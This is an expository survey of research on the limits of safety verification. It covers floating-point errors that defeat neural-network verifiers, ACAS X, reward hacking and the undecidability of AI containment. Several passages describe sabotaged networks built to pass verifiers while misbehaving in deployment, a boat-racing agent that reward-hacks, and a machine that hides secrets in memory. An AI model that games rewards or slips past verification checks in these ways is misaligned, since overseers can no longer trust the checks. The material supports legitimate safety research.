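Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, usually by splitting the problem into cases. The number of cases can double with every ReLU neuron, so many verifiers are incomplete: they compute quick bounds and sometimes fail to prove a true claim. A sound verifier, complete or not, never declares a network safe if it is unsafe in the mathematical model the verifier uses. Nearly all verifiers model the network as computing with real numbers.

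### Why the order of addition matters

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits. This is enough to store every whole number up to $2^{53}$, but not $2^{53}+1$, because the next available number is $2^{53}+2$. When a result falls exactly halfway between two available numbers, the usual rule rounds it to the one whose last binary digit is even, which here is $2^{53}$. So if a computer adds $2^{53} + 1 + 1$ from left to right, it loses each 1 and ends with $2^{53}$. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets the correct answer, $2^{53}+2$.

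Each neuron in a large network may add hundreds of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. When many processors share the work, the order can change from one run to the next.

Rounding can make a simple theorem false. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, a larger input never produces a smaller output, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does.

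Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed early on that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on networks that recognise handwritten digits or small colour photographs. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove that no small change to the image would alter the network's answer. Then they applied the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer and randomly adjusted the resulting image's pixels by around two ten-millionths until the running network gave a different answer.

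Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of the same arithmetic, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. An implementation that trades accuracy for speed accounted for 32 of those successes, in 64 attempts. An incomplete verifier called CROWN did not make these mistakes, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything about the adjusted images. But Jia and Rinard could cause errors in CROWN too when they designed the network themselves.

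Jia and Rinard suggest that verifiers account for every rounding, or that networks use a grid of numbers coarse enough that rounding errors cannot move a result to a different grid point. They reject verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, such as changes of up to 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the extra 0.00001 covers the error, and a network's designer can make the error much larger.

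### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that the network would produce in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself rounds. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network could produce, which theoretical soundness does not guarantee.

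The sum above shows why. A careful verifier rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. If it adds the two 1s first, every step is exact, and it reports the single value $2^{53}+2$. This is the true sum, so the verifier is theoretically sound, but a deployed network that adds from left to right will output $2^{53}$. If the verifier also adds from left to right, its range is $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+4$, which contains both values.

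To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added a component to a digit classifier whose output depends on the precision or the order of the additions. The component does nothing in some settings and changes the network's answers in others. One modified network was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at another. Another, run on the same graphics processor with the same library, was 0.11% accurate when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it classified them ten at a time.

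They ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 test images per network. A verifier passed if it never declared a sabotaged network safe.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order, easiest | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (all three configurations), GCP-CROWN | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | failed | passed | passed | failed |

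Szász and colleagues designed the easiest order network so that ranges computed in the usual left-to-right order would include the bad output, and every verifier passed. They attribute the passes on the harder one to luck, since those verifiers may have used wider ranges or happened to add in a different order. Failures on the precision network are more serious, because it misbehaved on real machines, while the hardest order network did not in any of the eight environments they tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to know which orders a complicated environment might use.

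Practical soundness takes more computation because the verifier has to cover every order of addition the deployed system might use. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. The verifier could save work by following only the order that gives the smallest result, but Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers does not always find that order. They suspect that the problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no method is likely to solve every large case quickly. If the deployed system always uses one known order and precision, the verifier can follow that order.

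### A transfer theorem for rounding

A long-established formula in numerical analysis bounds the error of a sum in any order, so a proof can cover all the orders without searching through them. For three numbers, the bound is slightly more than $2u$ times the sum of their absolute values, where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding ($2^{-53}$ in 64-bit arithmetic). For $2^{53} + 1 + 1$, the bound is just above 2, and the error in the worst order is exactly 2.

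Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds a transfer theorem on formulas of this kind, starting from a simple check for networks that compute with real numbers. The margin $m(x)$ is the score of the winning class minus the score of a rival class. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images, and $m(x) > L\varepsilon$, then no change to the image of size $\varepsilon$ or less can make the rival win. The two-pixel classifier passed a check of this form because its margin was 1.2 and could change by at most 5 × 0.1.

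A network that rounds has no such $L$, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray therefore keeps the $L$ of the exact network and accounts for rounding separately. His condition is

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - \left(E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}\right) > 0$$

where $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the rounded network actually produces. The argument moves from the rounded network to the exact one at the original image, which costs at most $E_{\text{ctr}}$. It then moves to the changed image within the exact network, which costs at most $L\varepsilon$, and finally returns to the rounded network, which costs at most $E_{\text{ball}}$. If the margin is still positive after these three deductions, the rounded network gives the same answer for every image within $\varepsilon$, provided that no number grows too large for the format. The theorem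 includes a check for that too.

Murray calculates the error one layer at a time. If $D_{\ell-1}$ limits the error entering layer $\ell$, the error leaving it is at most

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ is roughly the most the layer can stretch its input, and $\beta_\ell$ is the new rounding error the layer adds. This error grows with $n$, the number of products in each sum, and with $u$. A small colour photograph supplies 3,072 numbers to the first layer, so $nu$ is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it is 1.5, so the limit on the error can be larger than the sum itself.

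Murray also looked for counterexamples to the real-number check. He used a certifier that had a machine-checked proof and computed in exact fractions, so the certifier's own rounding could not have caused them. The image changes in these counterexamples were between $10^{-16}$ and $5 \times 10^{-15}$ in size for 64-bit networks, and between $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for 32-bit ones. For 16-bit networks they were between 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than at 32 bits but still well below the 0.141 to 0.3 that researchers usually test on these networks.

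At the usual distances, Murray found no counterexamples for normally trained 32-bit networks. He then altered a digit classifier's weights so that its rounding errors grew by a factor of about a million, which lowered its accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The exact certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual distance, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. He found 204 and 370 for two other altered networks. An engineer who trains a 32-bit network in the ordinary way therefore has little reason to worry about rounding. That assurance does not extend to a network from a stranger, because a certifier that assumes real numbers cannot tell an altered network from an ordinary one.

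The new check rejected every approval for which Murray had a counterexample. For normal 32-bit networks, it usually reduces the share of images certified only slightly. That share fell from 95.74% to 95.50% for test images of handwritten digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for colour photographs. Running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual difference raised the share for colour photographs to 32.95%. At 16 bits, the check certified nothing, but 16-bit networks may still be safe, because the formula assumes that all the rounding errors push in the worst direction.

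Murray lists DeepPoly and DeepZ among the few verifiers that are sound for floating-point networks, yet both failed two of the tests by Szász and colleagues. Both findings can be true because an allowance for rounding at one precision or order of operations may not hold at another. Murray's formula covers every order, but only for a stated number format and standard rounding, and he leaves special hardware shortcuts to future work. A useful certificate therefore has to specify the arithmetic it assumes.

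### Rechecking the verifier's work

Rounding can also cause mistakes inside the verifier, and a proof certificate guards against these. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but checking a verifier's claim that none exists requires a certificate. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the usual certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

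The small network above shows how the multipliers work. In the case where $x_2$ is at least $x_1$, its equations are

$$y - 2h_2 + h_1 = 0, \qquad h_2 - x_2 + x_1 = 0, \qquad h_1 - 2x_1 - x_2 = 0$$

Multiplying them by 1, 2 and −1 and adding the results gives $y - x_2 + 4x_1 = 0$. But if $y$ were 1.5 or more, the left side would be at least 0.5, since $x_2$ is at most 1 and $x_1$ is at least 0. So this case contains no counterexample. In the other case $h_2$ is 0, and the first equation alone is enough. The verifier may have taken a long time to find the multipliers, but checking them takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

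The checker can do that arithmetic in exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates of this kind so that nobody has to trust the program that found them. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for certificates from the verifier Marabou. They used Imandra, a theorem prover that can both run programs and prove things about them. They proved that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the equations and limits described in the certificate have no solution. On average, their checker took between 4.5 and 5 times as long as the original verification and checking.

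This greatly reduces $p_{\text{proof}}$, the risk of a faulty proof, but the equations describe a network that uses exact arithmetic. A certificate could pass Imandra's check even if rounding errors lead the deployed network to a different answer.

Results about a network also have to fit into proofs about the machine it controls. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects network verifiers to theorem provers for this purpose, but leaves rechecking the verifiers' certificates in those provers to future work. Proofs about such machines also involve the second assumption, that time is continuous.

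### Controllers that act at intervals

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. In continuous time, a controller that brakes fully as soon as the wall is 40 metres away is safe.

Now suppose the controller reads its sensors every half second. It may take a reading just before the vehicle reaches the 40-metre mark and not brake. By the next reading the vehicle has gone another 10 metres, so it starts braking with only 30 metres left and hits the wall at 10 m/s. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the controller could act between readings.

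To fix this, the vehicle must brake at any reading where waiting for the next one would leave too little room to stop. At a constant speed, that means braking unless the wall is at least 50 metres away. If the vehicle might accelerate at 2 m/s² between readings, it could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 44.1 metres, so the minimum distance rises to 54.35 metres.

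Control engineers often prove safety with a barrier function, a number $h$ that is zero or more exactly when the system is in a chosen safe set. For the vehicle, $h$ can be the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. The controller may choose any command that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, so in continuous time it can never become negative. A large $k$ lets the controller leave its braking until later.

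With $k = 4$ per second, a speed of 20 m/s and a wall 42 metres away, $h$ is 2 and the condition allows the vehicle to brake as gently as 3 m/s². If the controller holds that command for half a second, the vehicle ends up 32.4 metres from the wall at 18.5 m/s. Even at full braking it then needs 34.2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. With readings every quarter of a second, the same rule leaves just enough room to stop. As long as the vehicle isn't speeding up, the rule is safe whenever $k$ times the interval is at most 1.

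There is a more general repair for systems whose motion is harder to calculate. Suppose that while the controller holds a command, the quantity $dh/dt + kh$ can change at a rate of at most $c$. If the interval between readings is $T$, the controller can require at each reading that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + k\,h \ge cT$$

The left side can fall by at most $cT$ before the next reading, so it stays at zero or above and the continuous-time argument works again. This transfer theorem has the same form as Murray's. It adds to the old condition an allowance for the difference between the models, and the allowance shrinks as the interval does. The allowance makes the vehicle brake earlier than it has to, and if $cT$ is too large, there may be no permitted command.

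### Proofs about steps and proofs about motion

A hybrid system combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. For example, a computer chooses a command for a vehicle, which then moves according to differential equations until the computer chooses again. Someone who models only one part can miss a danger in the other.

A model that checks positions once a second can miss a collision. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second might be 1,200 feet apart at one check and, having passed each other, 1,200 feet apart again at the next, so the model would record no moment when they were close.

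A purely continuous model can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a steering system corrects a vehicle's distance from the centre of a lane, $x$, at a rate of $4x$ per second. In continuous time, the distance always shrinks towards zero. If the system holds each correction for 0.6 seconds, it moves the vehicle by $2.4x$ and leaves it $1.4x$ away on the other side, so the distance grows with each correction.

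In 2012 the computer scientist André Platzer proved that every true claim in his logic for hybrid systems has a proof that starts from facts about differential equations alone, and another that starts from facts about discrete steps alone. So neither style of proof is more powerful in principle. But the reduction to discrete steps uses all sufficiently small steps and a bound on the error they cause, so a proof for half-second steps does not by itself establish the claim for continuous motion, or vice versa. A fixed interval still needs an allowance like $cT$.

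Theorem provers can also transfer a safety proof from one description of a hybrid system to another. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) does this by proving that the new description refines the old one. One of its examples is ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which engineers have compared a discrete model and a continuous one in unusual detail.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X

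The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to tell pilots when to climb, descend or hold their course to avoid another aircraft. Its designers used a Markov decision process, in which each aircraft climbs, descends or turns with estimated probabilities, and divided the possible positions and speeds into a grid. A computer then searched for the advice with the best expected result. Any near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, carried a large penalty. Each piece of advice also carried a small penalty, because unnecessary instructions disturb pilots. The search produced a very large table of scores that the aircraft uses in flight.

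In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared this table with a model that has no grid and no probabilities. In this model, the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. The pilot receives an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" and may follow it in any way that meets a minimum acceleration after a limited delay. For each instruction, they worked out a region of positions and speeds from which no permitted response leads to a near collision. They proved these regions safe with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

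The ACAS X proof uses two formulas for each region and shows that they are equivalent. One covers every future moment, which suits the safety argument. The other describes the region's boundary directly, so a computer can test a grid point with simple arithmetic. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and offers a method that generates boundary formulas automatically.

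The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 grid points. Jeannin and colleagues counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice was outside the safe region while some other available advice was inside it. They found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples (2.3% of the points) with a pilot who takes three seconds to respond, and 2.4% with one who responds immediately. The remaining points were not all safe, because they include those where no available advice was inside the safe region.

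In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass at a safe distance. The table's instruction is to stop climbing, and about 22 seconds later the aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically, with almost no horizontal separation. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving. A later paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports that the developers had independently found this kind of behaviour in their own simulations.

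Many of the other counterexamples arose because the rival model required each instruction to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can change its advice every second. The designers often chose to begin with a mild instruction and strengthen it only if necessary. The 2016 paper therefore added a second condition, which accepts an instruction if a later one can still prevent a near collision.

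Under the original condition, the later paper found about 15 billion counterexamples among about 196 billion states, or nearly 8%. Under the new condition, it found between 32 million and 899 million among all 648 billion states, depending on how fast the pilot reacted and how sharply the aircraft could accelerate. These counterexamples deserve more attention because, in the model, the system may be unable to correct its first instruction even though a better one was available. However, the condition is cautious, so some of them may be harmless.

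The reasoning used for the sampled vehicle also applies when ACAS X gives no instruction. The pilot may then climb or descend freely until the next decision one second later, so giving no instruction counts as safe only if some instruction at that point would still work. In one counterexample, the table gives no instruction while an aircraft 1,000 feet overhead is descending. If the pilot climbs for that second, even the strongest instruction to descend cannot prevent a near collision.

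The comparison assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds perfectly, and it leaves out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground. It also tests only the grid points. Between them, ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points, so an instruction can have the best score inside a grid cell even if it doesn't have the best score at any corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

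Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later dropped the assumption of straight flight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, they let the other aircraft manoeuvre by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. Even a pilot who isn't hostile may get in the way out of confusion, so the proof has to cover the second pilot's worst choice. For several versions of the game, they found conditions under which the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

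These results still require a limit on the other aircraft's acceleration, and the first aircraft must be able to overcome the other's worst manoeuvre. No proof could remove that requirement entirely, because a sufficiently agile aircraft can force a collision whatever the other pilot does.

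## Finite and infinite sets of policies and programs

Two well-known negative results in AI safety can change when the model allows only finitely many policies or programs instead of infinitely many. One is about training an agent on an imperfect reward, and the other is about checking whether a program is safe.

### The cleaning robot

Designers can rarely write down a reward that captures everything they want, so they train an agent on a proxy, a simpler reward that stands in for the true one. An agent in a boat-racing game, for example, spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this kind of failure. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total rewards that a policy $\pi$ collects under two reward functions. The functions are hackable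 on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward function and a true reward function are unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward. This is always the case if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, which makes them equivalent, or if one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes it trivial. The question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

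Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1). The owner mentions only the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy is (1, 1, 0). If the robot either cleans each room or leaves it alone, it has eight possible policies. A policy with a higher proxy value than another cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so its true value is at least as high, even if only the other policy cleans the kitchen. The two rewards are therefore unhackable.

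Even with this guarantee, a robot that earns the highest possible proxy reward may never clean the kitchen, because cleaning two rooms has the same proxy value as cleaning all three.

Small changes to the rewards can remove even this guarantee. If the owner mentions only the attic, cleaning the attic has a higher proxy value than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true value. A proxy that gives every room the same reward, (1, 1, 1), is unhackable when the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) but hackable when it is (1, 1.5, 3), because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together.

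Suppose the rewards are the original ones, but the robot can now clean each room with any probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen, all the time, has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. The rewards and the house are unchanged, but the larger set of policies makes the rewards hackable.

### Why the number of policies matters

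The explanation lies in visit counts. A policy's visit count for an action in a situation, $F^\pi(s,a)$, is the average number of times the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, usually with less weight on later times. The value of the policy is the sum

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for that action. The value is therefore linear in the visit counts. For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are simply the probabilities of cleaning the three rooms, and all the policies with a given value lie on a flat plane.

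A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy close enough to it. Skalse and colleagues proved that on any such set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. To see why, start with the policy of a robot that cleans each room half the time. The policies with the same true value lie on one plane through this policy, and those with the same proxy value lie on another. Because the planes cross, there is a wedge between them where the proxy value is higher and the true value is lower. Raising the attic's probability to 0.6 and lowering the kitchen's to 0.3 moves the policy into that wedge. The proxy value rises from 1 to 1.1, while the true value falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

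If the two planes coincide, there is no wedge, and the rewards either rise together or move in opposite directions. Rewards that move in opposite directions are hackable. If they rise together, they are equivalent, because linearity extends the agreement from this one point to every policy.

The result still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy value, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because Skalse and colleagues proved that both sets also contain open sets. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only 1% of the time, has a proxy value of 0.01, while one that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy value of 0. But the first robot's true value is 0.99 lower.

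On a finite set of policies, the opposite is true. For any reward function, there is another that is non-trivial, unhackable with it and not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the reward function into its own negative. Finitely many policies allow only finitely many comparisons, so there is a first point at which a strict preference becomes a tie. No preference has reversed by then, so the proof uses the reward function at that point.

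The cleaning robot is a small example of the same process. As the reward for the kitchen falls from 1, the first strict preference disappears at 0, where cleaning only the kitchen ties with doing nothing. Below 0, that preference reverses.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original statement of this theorem omits a necessary condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Suppose the robot has only two policies, cleaning everything and cleaning nothing. A non-trivial reward function must rank one above the other, so any two such functions either agree completely or are hackable. The condition is easy to meet, and the cleaning robot's eight policies meet it. Researchers found the omission when they tried to prove the theorem for a different model, and finding such omissions is one benefit of attempting a second proof.

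The change from finite to infinite sets is also more gradual than it appears from the two theorems. Suppose the true reward is still $(1, 1, 1)$, the proxy is $(1, 1, k)$, and the robot can choose its cleaning probabilities only in steps of $1/N$. If the robot cleans the attic with probability $(N-1)/N$, switching to always cleaning the kitchen raises the true value by $1/N$. The proxy value must not fall, so $k$ must be at least $1 - 1/N$. A similar comparison gives an upper limit of $1 + 1/N$, and between these limits the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders.

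| Step in each probability | Number of policies | Kitchen rewards that keep the proxy unhackable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no randomising) | 8 | 0 to 2 |
| 1/2 | 27 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1/10 | 1,331 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1/100 | 1,030,301 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| any probability | infinite | exactly 1 |

A large enough finite set therefore leaves the designer almost no more room for error than an infinite one.

### Imperfect world models

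Some agents plan with a world model, which predicts the result of each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the definition of Skalse and colleagues to these models. Two world models are exploitable if, with the same reward function, some policy is better than another under the first model but worse under the second. If an agent plans with one model and the other describes reality, a policy that looks better to the agent can actually be worse.

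The original proof does not work here. A policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the predicted probabilities, because where one action leads affects the results of every later action. The new proof relies on the value being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. At each policy, it compares the directions in which the values under the two world models rise fastest. If some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other, a small step forwards and a small step backwards along that line give two policies that the world models put in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set of policies, the agreement extends to all policies because the values are ratios of polynomials, and the world models are equivalent.

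The same reasoning covers two reward functions, so it provides a second proof of the result about open sets. This proof is only partly independent of the first, because it uses a lemma about visit counts from Skalse and colleagues, and a mistake in that lemma would undermine both proofs.

The guarantee for finite sets does not carry over to world models. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, starting in either with equal probability, and earns 1 for sweeping in the first room or mopping in the second. It has three policies: always do the right job, always do the wrong job, and always sweep. Whatever a world model predicts about the robot's movements, always doing the right job earns a reward every time, always doing the wrong job never does, and always sweeping falls in between. All world models are therefore equivalent, so no pair of the guaranteed kind exists. This counterexample is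 harmless in practice, since even a very inaccurate world model ranks the three policies correctly. Nobody has yet found the exact conditions under which a finite set allows such pairs.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a limit on the size of the reversals instead. Two world models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the difference in value is more than $\varepsilon$ under both. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The sum of these weights, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. Suppose too that the probabilities the two models give to any event on the next step differ by at most $\delta$. The models are then not $\varepsilon$-exploitable, on any set of policies, as long as

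$$h \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

A simpler sufficient condition is $h < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. For example, if $\delta = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent plans about 10 steps ahead and the formula limits reversals to about 0.09, where the highest possible return is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent plans about 100 steps ahead and the limit is about 9, where the highest possible return is 100. Planning ten times as far ahead therefore makes the limit about a hundred times as large.

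The definition does not cover cases where the difference is large under only one of the models, so an agent can lose more than $\varepsilon$ by choosing a policy for its small predicted advantage. But in the longer example, the same calculation shows that each policy's two values differ by at most about 9, so an agent that picks the policy with the higher predicted value can lose at most about 18.

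A similar calculation works for rewards. The true and proxy values of a cleaning policy differ only by the probability of cleaning the kitchen, so in any reversal the two differences in value add up to at most 1. They therefore can't both exceed 0.5. Both equal 0.5 for the robot that cleans the attic half the time and the one that always cleans the kitchen.

### The policies of a trained system

Neither theorem describes a trained neural network exactly. Most such networks give each action a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities by small amounts, which suggests an infinite set of policies. But a network with a limited number of weights may be unable to adjust its behaviour in each situation separately. The set of policies it can represent is then infinite but contains no open set.

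Skalse and colleagues showed that a proxy can be hackable on some infinite sets of this kind and unhackable on others. Suppose the cleaning robot either does nothing or always cleans the attic and bedroom, and randomises only whether it cleans the kitchen. It has infinitely many policies, but the proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable because every policy that does some cleaning beats doing nothing under both rewards. If the robot instead cleans the attic with any probability or always cleans the kitchen, the same proxy is hackable.

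A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so strictly speaking the set of policies is always finite. This helps little, because the steps between the numbers are so small that the system resembles the bottom rows of the table. Making the finished system deterministic, for instance by always taking the most probable action, does not help much either. The theorem for finite sets shows that some suitable proxy exists, but not that the designer has found one, and training may already have passed through many randomised policies.

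The infinite model is therefore safer for judging a proxy, but it can exaggerate the danger. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if training would never reach the misranked policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy would have a low proxy value and a high true value, but an agent finding it by accident is not a realistic concern. They also cite experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They recommend treating a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment.

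### Can one program check all the others?

The other negative result concerns programs instead of policies. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt on that input. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used his result to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine.

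Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then harms people. The new program causes harm exactly when $T$ halts on $I$, so the checker could solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker can exist.

By Rice's theorem, a more general result from 1953, any property that depends only on what a program computes is undecidable, unless all programs have it or none do. Undecidable means that no procedure gives the right answer for every program. If "aligned" means that a program's outputs always meet some standard, alignment is undecidable.

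To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program on any input and can perform at least one harmful operation. Designers might reasonably decline to build such a machine, but Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs would be of no use, because a superintelligence would use a language in which any program is possible and would take the state of the world as its input. But even though no single procedure can check every program in such a language, many individual programs are easy to prove harmless, such as one that only prints "hello".

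### Machines that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, replaced arbitrary programs with machines that always halt. They published a later version as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, a program can run it on all $2^L$ of them and check each output with a judge, a function that approves or rejects outputs, so alignment with that judge is decidable.

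Halting alone does not make safety decidable, however. For any $T$ and $I$ as before, we can write a program that reads a text and runs $T$ on $I$ for as many steps as the text has letters. The program gives a harmful output if $T$ has halted by then and a harmless one otherwise. This program halts on every text. But some text produces the harmful output exactly when $T$ eventually halts on $I$, so no procedure can decide, for every program of this kind, whether it is safe. The result therefore depends on the fixed length of the inputs as well as on halting. A chatbot with a maximum length for both its input and its answer satisfies both conditions, but an agent that keeps receiving new information indefinitely does not.

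Even when the question is decidable, answering it may take far too long. A computer can quickly try all 65,536 images for the two-pixel classifier. But a small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 levels each, or 24,576 bits, so the number of possible photographs has about 7,400 digits.

Melo and colleagues suggest an easier approach, which is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with an approved one. Every output the system releases then meets the judge's standard, and nobody has to verify the network. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge. Also, a judge that checks outputs one at a time may approve a series of actions that together do harm.

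They warn that loops can undo the guarantee. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one, and an agent may call the model repeatedly. They fix this with a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

### Properties of how a program works

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to using Rice's theorem because it covers what a program computes, not how. It is easy, for instance, to decide whether a program has exactly 100 states, even though some programs do and others don't. Fox argues that containment depends partly on how a program works. A machine might write a secret in its memory and erase it before answering, and someone watching the memory could learn the secret even though the output is harmless. Running time also matters, since a driverless bus that takes a minute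 to choose how to avoid a crash is unsafe even if it would eventually choose well.

Fox proves that Rice's theorem does not apply to any property that requires a program to finish within a time limit, because one can always slow a program down without changing its answers. He accepts that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs, as it does in Alfonseca and colleagues' definition. He regards the question as open for his own definition, though he suspects that containment is undecidable there too.

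His objection blocks the proof that uses Rice's theorem, but not the direct argument from the halting problem, which still works whenever running $T$ in isolation leaks nothing. A time limit does not make safety decidable either if longer inputs get more time. The program that runs $T$ for one step per letter of input can be made to meet such a limit, and whether all its outputs are safe is still undecidable.

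### Fixed machines and all finite machines

When researchers limit the machine, the question often becomes decidable but very hard. Großmann (2026) reviews several such results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case.

For transformers, the networks behind language models, the difficulty of verification depends on details of the model. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers a simplified type in which each attention step looks at a single position in the text. Deciding whether two of these transformers always give the same answer is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. The paper also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for transformers closer to those in use if their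 numbers can have any finite precision. With a fixed precision, verification is known to be at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that finite machines do not solve the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide which statements in first-order logic, a standard formal language, are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a program's run as a grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each memory cell. For any program, one can write a statement that is true of a finite grid only if the grid records a complete run that ends. Such a grid exists exactly when the program halts, so a procedure that decided truth in all finite structures would solve the halting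 problem.

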